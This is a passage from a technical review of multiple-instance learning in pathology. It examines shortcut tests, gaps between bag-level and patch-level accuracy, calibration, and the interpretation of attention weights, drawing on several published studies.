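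Four models went from a perfect ranking to a perfectly inverted one, and their test accuracy was zero. Attention pooling here means the layer that Ilse and colleagues proposed, which many later pathology models build on. Raff and Holt suspect that those later models share the problem because they make predictions in basically the same way.

Depth isn't the cause of these failures, because some shallow models fail too. Raff and Holt also trained seven methods that use support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, on 1,000 bags or fewer. Two that judge a bag by its highest-scoring instance reached a test AUC of 1.000, but two that compare whole bags with one another, NSK and STK, scored 0.000.

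The failing models learned a rule that fits the training data. Every training bag's label can be predicted either from the presence of a positive instance or from the absence of poison. The labels don't favour either rule, and the models lack the assumption that would exclude the second. Raff and Holt argue, in effect, that people choose MIL because they already know which rule holds. A pathologist knows that tumour cells make a slide cancerous and that missing healthy tissue doesn't. If a model can't use that knowledge, its users have no guarantee that it will work when the other tissue on the slide changes.

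### Tests for bags that need two things

Many bags need more than one kind of instance, as the beach photograph needs both sand and water. The remaining tests use the threshold assumption, which covers such cases. Let $c_k$ be the number of instances of concept $k$ in a bag, and $t_k$ the minimum number required. Then

$$Y = 1 \iff c_k \ge t_k \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

With one concept and a threshold of 1, the threshold assumption is the same as the standard assumption. Raff and Holt therefore treat any model that fails the first test as invalid under the threshold assumption too, even if it passes the other two tests. Those two tests both use two concepts, and a positive bag needs at least one instance of each.

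The second test also moves the poison from the negative bags to the positive ones. Instances of one concept have values near 2, and instances of the other have values near 3. Each negative bag contains one instance of one concept, and each positive bag contains one to four instances of each.

The third test has no poison, but a model can do well in training just by counting concept instances. The concepts have values near −2 and near 2. In training, a negative bag holds one concept once or twice, and a positive bag holds each concept once or twice. A model that called a bag positive if it held three or more concept instances would be right about every negative bag and three quarters of the positive ones. The negative test bags contain 35 to 40 instances of a single concept, so a counting model ranks them above all the positive bags.

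| Model | Second test, training AUC | Second test, test AUC | Third test, training AUC | Third test, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.744 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.997 | 0.678 | 0.995 | 0.000 |
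| Hopfield network | 0.540 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

Attention pooling solved the second test completely and was slightly worse than chance on the third, while TransMIL did the reverse. Raff and Holt infer that TransMIL can learn that two concepts must occur together but can also learn to treat an absence as evidence that a bag is positive. The graph network's results on the third test suggest that it is counting. CausalMIL officially passes both tests, but its test AUC on the second is 0.500, the same as random guessing.

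The failures of mi-Net don't count against it in the same way, because it is designed only for the standard assumption and can't represent a rule that requires both concepts. On the third test, taking the maximum should give an AUC of roughly 0.5. If mi-Net scores one concept above the other, positive bags score higher than every negative bag that contains the lower-scoring concept, but lower than nearly every negative bag with dozens of draws from the higher-scoring one.

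The value of 0.000 on the second test is much harder to explain. Raff and Holt attribute it to overfitting, and they note that removing the poison from the test bags doesn't change mi-Net's results. But overfitting should push a model towards chance, not towards a perfectly inverted ranking. The value also seems impossible for mi-Net as they describe it. A positive test bag has the same distribution of background instances as a negative one and at least as many instances of either concept, plus the poison. mi-Net takes the maximum over a bag's instances, and extra instances can't lower a maximum. Whatever scores it gives to single instances, positive bags must therefore tend to score at least as high as negative ones, so the AUC should be at least 0.5 apart from sampling error. Something in the code or the evaluation probably differs from the description.

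MI-Net's figures on the same test have a similar problem. Its test accuracy is 0.000, which would require every positive bag to score below the decision threshold and every negative bag above it. The AUC would then be 0, but the reported value is 0.827. The second test is therefore weak evidence about either model. The first test has no such conflict for the four models that failed outright, because their accuracy and AUC are both zero.

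### How much a pass or a failure proves

The Hopfield network belongs in neither group. Raff and Holt count it as a failure on the first test, and their claim that none of the five most prominent deep models respects the standard assumption depends on including it. But its training AUC was 0.495, so it doesn't meet their own criterion for failure. They acknowledge that it struggled to learn the training data in all three tests, even when they varied its size and depth. Since it never learned the labels, it can't have learned them by a shortcut. The fair count is four failures out of five, with the fifth model effectively untested.

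Small departures from 0.5 also mean little. If half of the 10,000 test bags are positive, the AUC of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 0.006. mi-Net's 0.496 on the third test is within one standard error of 0.5, although it fails the criterion read strictly. Attention pooling's 0.477 is about four standard errors below chance, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, but it's still far above the graph network's 0.000. Raff and Holt don't report how much the scores varied across repeated training runs, which would have helped to interpret the values in between.

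Passing is even less informative, because methods that ignore the bag rule can pass. SIL trains an ordinary classifier on instances that inherit their bag's label. It ignores the bag rule by design, yet it passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998. Inherited labels can produce good rankings, as they did on the tumour slides without ink, and here the classifier also learns from them that poison is negative. The decision threshold is less reliable, and SIL's test accuracy was only 0.766. MICA, which also has no mechanism to enforce the rule, reached a test AUC of 1.000. MissSVM, which does follow the rule, barely passed with an AUC of 0.551 after training on only 200 bags. Raff and Holt conclude that their tests are "not certificates of correctness" and recommend them for finding faulty methods.

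The proof that a failing model has learned the forbidden rule is a little too strong. It relies on the claim that only two logical rules separate the training bags, one based on the presence of a positive instance and one based on the absence of poison. But a trained network outputs a number, which can combine both signals. For example, a model could give a bag two points if the poison is absent and one point if a positive instance is present. Positive training bags then get 3 points and negative ones get 0, so the ranking is perfect. At test, a positive bag gets 1 point and a negative bag gets 2, so the AUC is 0 even though the model has learned to detect positive instances. If the weights are swapped, positive test bags get 2 points and negative ones get 1, so the model passes with an AUC of 1 while still relying partly on the poison. The test therefore detects which signal dominates, and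 it can miss a considerable dependence on the forbidden one.

Max pooling blocks shortcuts like the poison, but a model that passes the first test can still learn one like the ink dot. The poison appears in negative bags during training, where the bag label means that every instance is negative. The ink appears in positive bags, where the label doesn't determine which instances are positive. If the test were reversed, with the decoy in positive training bags and negative test bags, mi-Net could fail it without violating the standard assumption.

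### From bag predictions to instance scores

All three tests score bag predictions. Raff and Holt didn't measure whether any model ranked the positive instances above the background, so any conclusion about instance scores from a failed test is an inference.

The clearest case is a model that has learned only the absence rule, so its positive prediction for a training bag doesn't depend on any instance in the bag. The "Single" method of Early and colleagues scores each instance as its own bag. Under this method, every background instance gets the same high score as a true positive, so the instance AUC within a positive training bag is 0.5. An attention map of the bag would look no emptier than usual, because the weights must sum to one and some instances would still stand out.

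Instance scores are harder to judge for models that combine the two signals. The model that gives one point for a positive instance and two for the absence of poison would invert its bag predictions at test, but it would still separate positive instances from background if it scored them one at a time. A test AUC of 0.000 is therefore compatible with either useless or fairly good instance scores. It does show that a model can predict bags correctly for a reason unrelated to any positive instance, so accurate bag predictions are not grounds for trusting the instance scores, which need to be checked separately.

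Pooling that combines separate instance scores can still allow the absence shortcut. With conjunctive pooling, which did best in Jang and Kwon's comparison, a model could give the poison a score of 0 and nearly all the attention, and give every other instance a score of 1. Its predictions would be right on the training bags and inverted on the test bags, and background instances would get the highest possible score. Raff and Holt's experiments didn't include conjunctive pooling, so it is unknown whether training would produce this solution. Plain averaging of instance scores has a milder version of this weakness. Five scores of 1 average to 1, and adding a poison instance with a score of 0 lowers the average to 0.83, which is enough to rank the training bags correctly. Pooling rules out the absence shortcut only if adding an instance can never lower the bag prediction, as with the maximum.

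For mi-Net, the bag results do give some information about instances. Its negative training bags contain background and poison, and its positive ones contain background and positive instances, so a training AUC of 0.998 requires at least one positive instance to outscore the rest in nearly every positive bag. The AUC does not show whether mi-Net also found the other positive instances.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

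Raff and Holt made their poison as easy as possible for a network to exploit. It occurs in every negative training bag and in no positive one, and its values lie far from those of any other instance. Once a network has used it to fit all the labels, little error remains from which to learn the harder signal. Real data would seldom be so extreme. If a harmless kind of tissue appeared on only 60% of normal slides and on no tumour slide, a model that relied on its absence alone would classify 80% of a balanced collection correctly. To do better, the model would have to learn about tumours, and it would probably end up using both signals.

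Raff and Holt don't measure how often natural datasets contain such a pattern. They call the accuracy gains of much earlier work "suspect" because any of those models could have been detecting an absence. The synthetic tests support that possibility, but they can't show whether the models did so on real benchmarks.

Raff and Holt's strongest practical case is an attacker who deliberately supplies the shortcut. In a "good word" attack, a spammer adds harmless words to a message, or a malware writer adds harmless content to a file, until the filter lets it through. They report that this has worked against commercial anti-virus products. The file is a bag with one malicious instance, and at test time the attacker adds instances associated with negative bags to this positive bag, exactly as their first test does. A model whose prediction can't fall when instances are added is immune to that attack.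 How often the pattern occurs naturally hardly matters here, since the attacker will create it.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, ran a version of the first test on pathology slides of real tissue. They used Camelyon16, a collection of 270 training and 129 test slides in which the task is to find breast cancer that has spread. They raised the green channel in a random 20% of the patches on normal training slides, then did the same to tumour slides at test time. All the bag-level methods they tested failed by Raff and Holt's criterion. This shows that the problem also occurs in far larger bags, and with features that a pretrained image network extracts from tissue rather than 16 random numbers. The shortcut was still artificial, and the test is slightly less clean than the original because the tint alters existing patches instead of adding new ones, so it also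 changes about a fifth of the tumour patches.

The *torchmil* software library (Castro-Macías, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) makes Raff and Holt's tests easy to run by including their datasets and implementations of 14 deep MIL models. According to the documentation for its *Single Concept Standard dataset*, users can choose the number of features, the number of background instances and the share of positive bags, so they could check how sensitive the first test is to its set-up. However, Castro-Macías and colleagues compare the 14 models only on Camelyon16, where attention pooling reaches a bag AUC of 0.957 and TransMIL 0.977. A shortcut that held on both the training slides and the official test slides would raise these figures, so high scores on Camelyon16 don't establish that a model follows the stated bag rule, which is what Raff and Holt tested.

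The torchmil library also contains a newer synthetic dataset, the *Shifted Mean MIL Dataset*, which tests whether a model can detect patterns among neighbouring instances. Each positive bag contains an unbroken run of instances whose features have a shifted mean. Tumour patches on a slide also tend to be next to one another, so this dataset captures a dependence between instances that Raff and Holt's tests leave out because they draw instances independently. It does not check for the absence shortcut.

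Training on unaltered slides gives more direct evidence about natural shortcuts. Liu and colleagues found that attention models reached a high patch AUC early in training, which then declined while the slide AUC continued to rise. They think the models first learn the obvious tumour patches and later fit the difficult slides by using context from the rest of the bag. The pattern fits a growing reliance on shortcuts, but memorising individual slides could also produce it. Neither explanation requires the models to use the absence of something as a signal.

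Although mi-Net follows the rule, it still performed poorly on the same data. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of it on several slides at a time, it often classified training slides correctly but their patches wrongly, and it frequently misclassified both slides and patches in the test set.

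## Instance scores measured against hidden labels

Researchers can check instance scores directly if someone has labelled the instances. They train a model on bag labels alone, then compare its scores with the instance labels.

### Early benchmarks

When Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling in 2018, they cited two findings from 2015 as reasons to doubt the instance scores of existing methods. Kandemir and Hamprecht had reported that instance-level methods labelled instances with low accuracy, and Cheplygina and colleagues had found that different methods disagreed about which instances were positive.

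Disagreement between models about instances is useful evidence because measuring it requires no hidden labels. Two models that each classify 95% of bags correctly must agree on at least 90% of the bags, but they need not agree on a single key instance. For example, both can classify every tumour slide correctly while flagging different tumour patches. When two models give the same patch opposite labels, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models may have learned to rely on the same irrelevant feature, such as an ink dot.

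In *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning*, Vanwinckelen, Tragante do O and colleagues (2016) compared the two analytically and in experiments. They found that the two accuracies differed greatly in practice, and they complained that classifying instances and classifying bags are often confused in the literature.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier flags each positive instance with probability $t$ and each negative one with probability $f$, its errors are independent, and a bag counts as positive if any instance is flagged. For a bag of $n$ instances, $k$ of them positive in a positive bag,

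$$P(\text{negative bag correct}) = (1-f)^n, \qquad P(\text{positive bag correct}) = 1-(1-t)^k(1-f)^{n-k}.$$

If each slide has 9,000 patches and each tumour slide has 10 tumour patches, a classifier that finds 30% of tumour patches and wrongly flags one healthy patch in 100,000 gets 91% of normal slides and 97% of tumour slides right. A classifier that finds 90% of tumour patches but wrongly flags one healthy patch in 1,000 flags at least one patch on practically every normal slide, so it labels nearly all slides cancerous. The second classifier has much higher patch recall but is useless for diagnosis. Raising its threshold might fix this, which is one reason to compare AUCs instead of accuracies, but bag and instance AUCs can also diverge.

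### CAMELYON16 and its outlines

These tests now mainly use whole-slide images, because pathologists have outlined the tumour in some public collections. The best known is CAMELYON16, the set of lymph node slides that Liu and colleagues used when they added the green tint. Software labels each patch by checking whether it lies inside an outline, while training uses only the slide's diagnosis.

*Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification* (Baručić and Kybic, 2025) divides each slide into 8,990 patches on average. Of the 400 slides, 159 contain tumour, with about 900 tumour patches each on average, so roughly 4% of all patches are positive.

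That average comes from a very uneven spread. In *SMMILe enables accurate spatial quantification in digital pathology using multiple-instance learning*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2025) used patches covering the same area of tissue and report that in most metastasis cases the tumour takes up only a few of them. A minority of slides with large tumours must therefore supply most of the positive patches, so any figure computed over all patches mainly reflects those slides. If one slide held 5,000 tumour patches and 100 others held 5 each, a model that found all of the large tumour but missed every small one would still have a patch recall of 91%.

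Small tumours make slides hard to classify because only a handful of patches among thousands contain tumour. *Contrastive Multiple Instance Learning* describes detecting metastases as harder than tasks in which the diseased tissue is larger and more diffuse. Small tumours also make a good instance AUC less useful than it looks. Suppose a model's patch AUC is 0.92, and its scores for tumour and healthy patches follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the healthy patches then flags 76% of the tumour patches. On a slide of 9,000 patches, that means 684 correct flags and 810 false ones if 900 patches contain tumour, but about 4 correct flags and 900 false ones if only 5 do.

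The hidden labels also contain errors, mostly at tumour edges. Gao and colleagues give two different rules for labelling a patch that is only partly tumour. In one passage, a patch in tasks like this one counts as tumour if it contains any tumour cells. In another, it takes the label of the annotation that covers most of it.

### Bag and instance AUC side by side

Baručić and Kybic trained four MIL methods on CAMELYON16 and two smaller problems. In one, a bag holds about 100 handwritten digits and is positive if it contains a 9. In the other, a bag holds the faces from one group photograph, with a median of seven, and is positive if anyone looks under twenty. They also trained a model on the instance labels, which shows roughly what the same network could do with full information. Each figure is an average over five runs.

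| Method | Slides, bag AUC | Slides, instance AUC | Digits, bag AUC | Digits, instance AUC | Faces, bag AUC | Faces, instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baručić and Kybic's method | 0.879 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Attention pooling | 0.877 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.874 | 0.765 |
| Additive pooling | 0.810 | 0.779 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.871 | 0.760 |
| mi-Net | 0.798 | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.868 | 0.777 |
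| Trained on instance labels | 0.857 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.861 | 0.826 |

The paper's own method trains a bag classifier and an instance classifier together. The mi-Net in this comparison pools with a smooth approximation of the maximum.

On the faces, the ranking of methods by instance performance was almost the reverse of their ranking by bag performance. Among the four MIL methods, mi-Net was the worst at classifying photographs and the best at classifying faces. On CAMELYON16, it was the worst at classifying slides and the second best at classifying patches. Even the model trained on instance labels, which had the best instance AUC on every dataset, classified slides less well than attention pooling and was last on the photographs. On the digits, bag AUC was useless for choosing between methods because it rounded to 1.000 for all of them, while the instance AUCs of the MIL methods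 ranged from 0.936 to 0.984.

Several of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On CAMELYON16, the standard error of the instance AUC is 0.024 for attention pooling and 0.012 for Baručić and Kybic's method, so the difference of 0.035 is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Attention pooling's lead over mi-Net on slides is about 1.8 standard errors. The table is stronger evidence that good bag scores don't guarantee good instance scores than it is for any exact ranking.

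Most instance AUCs on CAMELYON16 are higher than the bag AUCs. Baručić and Kybic say they expected this because most instances are negative, but the share of negatives doesn't by itself raise an AUC, which compares one positive with one negative at a time. A likelier explanation is that most of the instance comparisons are easy because they pair a patch from a large tumour with ordinary healthy tissue, whereas the bag AUC gives a slide with a tiny metastasis as much weight as a slide with a large one.

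The model trained on instance labels also helps to separate error caused by missing labels from error caused by the difficulty of the task. For faces, the best MIL method falls 0.223 short of a perfect instance AUC, and instance labels still leave a shortfall of 0.174, so most of the error comes from the difficulty of judging age from these features. For digits, instance labels cut mi-Net's shortfall from 0.016 to 0.001, so nearly all of its error comes from the missing labels. For CAMELYON16, attention pooling falls 0.112 short, and instance labels would remove a little over half of that.

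### Patch reliability on three slide collections

In *Beyond accuracy*, Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) call a model reliable if its patch scores match the outlined regions. They measured reliability on CAMELYON16, CATCH (350 slides of seven types of skin tumour in dogs) and TCGA BRCA (1,038 slides of two types of breast cancer), running each model with five random seeds.

They used three measures for patches and weighted them equally when ranking the models. The table below shows one, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to include more of the tumour. Random scores get an AUPRC equal to the share of positive patches, so the AUPRC, unlike the AUC, has no fixed chance level.

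| Model | CAMELYON16, slide AUC | CAMELYON16, patch AUPRC | CATCH, slide AUC | CATCH, patch AUPRC | BRCA, slide AUC | BRCA, patch AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| CLAM | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DTFD | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| ACMIL | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| MADMIL | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
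| Maximum of features | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Maximum of patch probabilities | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Mean of patch probabilities | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

CLAM, DTFD, ACMIL and MADMIL are all later designs built around attention.

On CAMELYON16, the model that averages patch probabilities gave the best patch scores but the worst diagnoses. A few tumour patches among thousands barely raise a slide's average, and ordinary differences in healthy tissue between slides can outweigh that rise. The model can still rank the patches within a slide correctly. The patch metrics also favour this model because Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues leave normal slides out of them, so scores that are too high all over a normal slide would spoil its diagnosis without affecting the reported AUPRC.

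Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues conclude that the mean of patch probabilities is the most reliable model overall. This conclusion depends heavily on CAMELYON16, since the attention designs have a higher AUPRC on the other two collections. It also depends on mutual information, one of their two other measures, which captures any statistical dependence between scores and outlines. When they dropped mutual information from the ranking, the mean of patch probabilities tied with ACMIL and MADMIL.

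Taking the maximum of features looks far worse than any other method. On CATCH it had the highest slide F1 score (0.94) and a slide AUC of 1.00, but its patch scores had practically no correlation with the outlines. Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues show a CAMELYON16 tumour slide that the model classified correctly while focusing on normal lymph node tissue. They call the model unsuitable wherever reliability is critical.

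That verdict partly reflects how the patches were scored, however. The maximum of features was scored by which patches the maximum had selected. When the maximum of patch probabilities was scored the same way, its AUPRC was 0.20 on CAMELYON16, 0.66 on CATCH and 0.61 on BRCA, as bad as the maximum of features. Scored by its patch probabilities, the same trained model had 0.55, 0.88 and 0.84. Selection leaves most patches tied at zero, so it can't rank the rest of a tumour however good the model is.

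Judging by these near-random results, the chance-level AUPRC is probably about 0.2 on the CAMELYON16 tumour slides and above 0.6 on the other two collections. An AUPRC of 0.59 on CAMELYON16 is therefore well above chance, while 0.65 on CATCH is no better than chance. Because the labels take only two values, even a perfect ranking has a Spearman correlation of just 0.69 with them when 20% of patches are positive. The 0.53 that the mean of patch probabilities achieved is therefore better than it seems.

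CATCH and BRCA also differ from CAMELYON16 in that their slide labels name the type of tumour, while their outlines show where the tumour is. A patch inside the outline that looks the same in every tumour type doesn't help a model predict the label, so the model may not score it highly. If a patch outside the outline does help identify the type, a high score for it counts as an error.

### Near-perfect slides, missed tumour

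Gao and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing their own method, SMMILe, against nine others on 3,850 slides from eight datasets covering six types of cancer. They ran each method twice, once on patch features from a network trained on everyday photographs and once on features from Conch, a model trained on 1.17 million captioned pathology images.

With Conch, most methods had slide AUCs above 0.97 on the tasks with one label per slide, and close to 1.00 on CAMELYON16 and two kidney collections. Patch results varied much more. Across the datasets, SMMILe's patch recall was 5 to 15 points above CLAM's and 9 to 40 points above DTFD's. Several of the other methods were about as precise as SMMILe, so their main error was missing tumour rather than flagging healthy tissue. A model trained on slide labels only has to find enough tumour to make the diagnosis, and these models often missed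 the rest.

Methods that ranked patches almost equally well could also differ widely in how well they labelled them. On CAMELYON16 with the photograph-trained features, SMMILe's patch AUC was only about 1 point above that of DSMIL, the next best method, but its F1 score was almost 24 points higher. Gao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the threshold, because most of the other methods would need a different one for each slide. Suppose tumour patches score 0.3 and healthy ones 0.1 on one slide, and 0.9 and 0.5 on another. Each slide is ranked perfectly, but a threshold of 0.2, which suits the first slide, flags every patch on the second, and a threshold of 0.6, which suits the second, flags none on the first.

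SMMILe's designers ran the comparison, so the size of its lead should be read with some caution. For five of the other methods, they took patch predictions from raw attention scores, which were never designed for a shared threshold. SMMILe has a separate component that learns to label patches across slides, so the F1 scores reflect how each method produces patch labels as much as what its model learned.

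Errors in the outlines probably don't explain SMMILe's lead. On two slides, a pathologist reviewed patches where SMMILe matched the outline and its three closest competitors did not. Only 2 of 42 patches on the lung slide and 2 of 37 on the stomach slide had ambiguous labels. Most of the reviewed patches lay at tumour margins, at boundaries between subtypes or in connective tissue within the tumour. The review left out the patches that SMMILe got wrong, so it can't show whether errors in the outlines disadvantaged SMMILe or its competitors more.

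### What moves the gap

Baručić and Kybic found that attention pooling and additive pooling got better at classifying bags but worse at classifying instances as the share of positive instances in each positive bag rose. They set this share by removing healthy patches from tumour slides and adult faces from positive photographs.

The result is surprising because removing the negative instances from positive bags makes the hidden labels easier to infer. Every instance can then take its bag's label without error, and the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning. The two methods didn't benefit, presumably because a few obvious positives per bag were enough to keep the bag loss low, so the other positives had little influence on training. Baručić and Kybic's method, which also trains on estimated instance labels, kept its instance performance high, and so did mi-Net.

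Gao and colleagues saw the same effect across datasets. With Conch features, SMMILe located tumour much better than the other methods on all but two datasets. One exception was CAMELYON16, where attention pooling, CLAM and DSMIL did about as well. When a tumour covers only a few patches, a model that detects enough of it to make the diagnosis has detected most of it. In the larger tumours of the lung and kidney collections, detecting only enough for the diagnosis leaves much more of the tumour unmarked. Small tumours are therefore harder to diagnose, but a model that diagnoses them correctly can also map them more completely.

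The best pooling method also depends on how much of the slide is tumour. Averaging patch probabilities gave the worst slide AUC on CAMELYON16 (0.58) and the joint highest on BRCA (0.98). Tumour probably fills more than half of a typical BRCA slide, so averaging loses little there.

Bag size affects instance scores mainly through false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one negative instance in 1,000, a seven-face photograph without children has no false alarms 99% of the time, while a normal slide of 9,000 patches almost always has at least one. Training on large bags therefore pushes a model to give high scores to very few instances, and the less obvious positives are the first to be scored low. None of these studies varied bag size while holding the share of positives fixed, so the separate effect of bag size is inferred from this argument, not measured.

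Better pretrained features help with both tasks. Gao and colleagues report that switching to Conch improved patch AUC and F1 scores by as much as 30% in most cases. The precision of the other methods rose to about SMMILe's level, but their recall stayed lower. Good features make tumour easier to tell from healthy tissue, but a model can still predict the bag label without finding all of the tumour.

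### Calibration of bags and of instances

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated for bags even if they are meaningless for instances. In *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues studied 8,824 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 1,457 patients in 11 hospitals. Each patient is a bag of 1 to 30 images with a single label, benign or malignant. They had no labels for individual images, so all their results are for bags.

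They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the difference between the predicted risk and the observed frequency in each group. A lower ECE is better. They divided the patients at random in one experiment and held out one hospital at a time in the other.

| Pooling | Random split, AUC | Random split, ECE | Held-out hospital, AUC | Held-out hospital, ECE |
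|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of image probabilities | 0.905 | 0.033 | 0.863 | 0.020 |
| Maximum of image probabilities | 0.904 | 0.172 | 0.861 | 0.144 |
| Mean of features | 0.893 | 0.069 | 0.867 | 0.100 |
| Maximum of features | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Gated attention | 0.906 | 0.087 | 0.871 | 0.106 |

Attention pooling was overconfident, with predictions too close to 0 or 1, and the plain mean of image probabilities was the best calibrated. Geysels and colleagues present this as a trade-off between telling patients apart and estimating their risk. On the random split, however, there was almost no trade-off, because the two methods' AUCs differed by only 0.001, well inside the confidence intervals.

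The first two rows pool the same image probabilities, but taking the maximum gives about five times the calibration error on the random split. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Patient-level calibration thus depends on the pooling step, and a low ECE doesn't show that the image scores are reliable. As with patches that inherit their slide's diagnosis, an image score of 0.8 means at best an 80% chance that the image comes from a patient with a malignant tumour, not an 80% chance that the image shows one.

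Liu and Ji (2024), in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*, tried to estimate uncertainty for the instances themselves. Their starting point is a way to read an instance score from nearly any bag classifier. If the classifier computes $g(\sum_k f(x_k))$, then skipping the sum gives a score for a single instance,

$$T(x) = g(f(x)).$$

This is the "Single" method of Early and colleagues, which treats an instance as a bag of one. Liu and Ji prove that $T$ is perfect if the bag classifier is, because a bag holding only $x$ has the same label as $x$.

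The proof requires a classifier that is right about every possible bag, including bags of one patch, and perfect results on real slides don't establish that. The model that flagged only ink was right about all 200 slides, but it would call a bag consisting of a single tumour patch normal. Liu and Ji acknowledge a related problem. Because $g$ is trained only on pooled features, the features of a single instance differ from its training inputs, and the uncertainty estimates tend to be too high. They therefore train an additional network to correct $T$ for each instance, and report large gains over other uncertainty methods, especially on instances.

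### Choosing a model without seeing the instances

Developers normally use validation data to choose the settings, the random seed and when to stop training. If those data have only bag labels, developers can't take instance errors into account when making these choices.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2024) varied two settings on the lung and prostate collections in *Accurate spatial quantification in computational pathology with multiple instance learning*, an earlier version of the SMMILe paper. The settings were the size of the regions that the method groups patches into and the number of times it samples from them. Slide-level results generally changed by no more than 1%, while patch-level results changed by 3 to 4%. The best region size also differed between the two collections. A developer with only slide labels could easily mistake the slide-level changes for noise and pick a setting with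 worse patch scores.

Slide results can also hide the effect of a whole component. In the journal version, the part of SMMILe that refines patch labels raised patch AUC by 3 to 6 points on the lung collection and one kidney collection with the photograph-trained features, but it had little effect on the slide results.

Random seeds can matter even more. Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues trained an additive version of ACMIL five times on BRCA. Its slide AUC was 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The Spearman correlation between its attention scores and the outlines averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so at least one of the five runs had a correlation no higher than about 0.1. The slide AUCs barely reflected these differences between the runs' attention maps. This model is an extreme case, and most of the other attention designs were much more stable. For example, plain attention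 pooling on CAMELYON16 had an AUPRC of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Choosing a design by its slide results would have failed on each collection. On CAMELYON16, DTFD has the highest slide AUC, but its patch AUPRC is 0.61, while another design reached 0.78. On CATCH, several models tie on slide AUC, and slide F1 would favour the maximum of features, whose patch scores Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues judged no better than chance. On BRCA, slide AUC would favour averaging, which has a patch AUPRC of 0.79, while another design reached 0.85.

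Deciding when to stop training has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that patch AUC peaked early, so choosing the version with the best slide AUC tends to select a later one with a worse map.

A sensible remedy would be to outline the tumour on a few slides and use them only for validation. A small set could reveal a gap as wide as the one between 0.61 and 0.78, but probably not one of 3 points. Instance labels would then have influenced the choice of model, though not its training, so a fair report of its localization would need a further set of outlined slides.

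### Where localization was good

Models trained only on bag labels sometimes locate positive instances nearly as well as supervised ones. On CAMELYON16, Baručić and Kybic's method had an instance AUC of 0.923, against 0.947 for the model trained on patch labels. On the digits, mi-Net reached 0.984 against 0.999. According to *Contrastive Multiple Instance Learning*, an early model by Courtiol and colleagues attended to the metastases that pathologists had outlined on CAMELYON16, at a time when most methods relied on annotated regions.

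These cases had favourable data. Negative bags were plentiful and contained the same kinds of negative instance as positive bags, which is close to what Doran and Ray's theory requires. A model can learn what healthy tissue looks like from normal lymph nodes, and the digits 0 to 8 appear in both kinds of bag. Positive instances also looked distinctive. Where the features were weaker, as with the faces, the instance AUC was only 0.826 even with full labels.

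Baručić and Kybic's results also depended on the amount of training data. They trained on subsets of 30 to 240 slides, and their method came close to the supervised model's patch results only with 240.

With Conch features, ordinary attention pooling matched SMMILe on CAMELYON16. This result depended on pathology-specific features, small tumours that left little to miss, and normal slides for comparison. It didn't hold for the lung, kidney, stomach and prostate collections, where the same kind of model with the same features missed more of the tumour.

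All of these figures come from test slides or images in the same collections as the training data. Geysels and colleagues held out entire hospitals, and the AUC of attention pooling fell from 0.906 to 0.871, but they had no image labels, so they could not measure the effect on instance scores.

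## What attention weights measure

Many of the heatmaps in these comparisons display attention weights. Reading these weights as instance scores goes back to Ilse and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that the weights make it possible to find key instances. They argued that the likely positive instances in a positive bag ideally get high weights, so the weights can serve as a proxy for an instance classifier's scores. They also concluded that the weights can produce a reliable heatmap.

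### The evidence for the original claim

Their evidence for this was a set of example images. In one, the model correctly classified a bag of 13 handwritten digits as positive and gave high weights to all the nines, which were the key instances. In another, a heatmap of colon tissue largely matched the patches containing epithelial cells, the type of cell in which colon cancer starts. Such examples show that key instances can get high weights, but not how often they do. Ilse and colleagues computed accuracies, F-scores and AUCs only for bags, although they could have evaluated instances in the colon dataset, which has class labels for 22,444 cell nuclei. They also rescaled the weights on the colon heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the highest weight was.

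Researchers still interpret the weights this way. For example, *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) says that attention scores help identify the patches most relevant to the diagnosis. However, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) says that the validity of MIL heatmaps "has barely been investigated".

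### Correct predictions with the weights in the wrong order

A model can classify every bag correctly while its weights rank the instances backwards. Suppose each bag holds two patches, and the bag score is the sum of weight times feature,

$$s = \sum_k a_k f_k.$$

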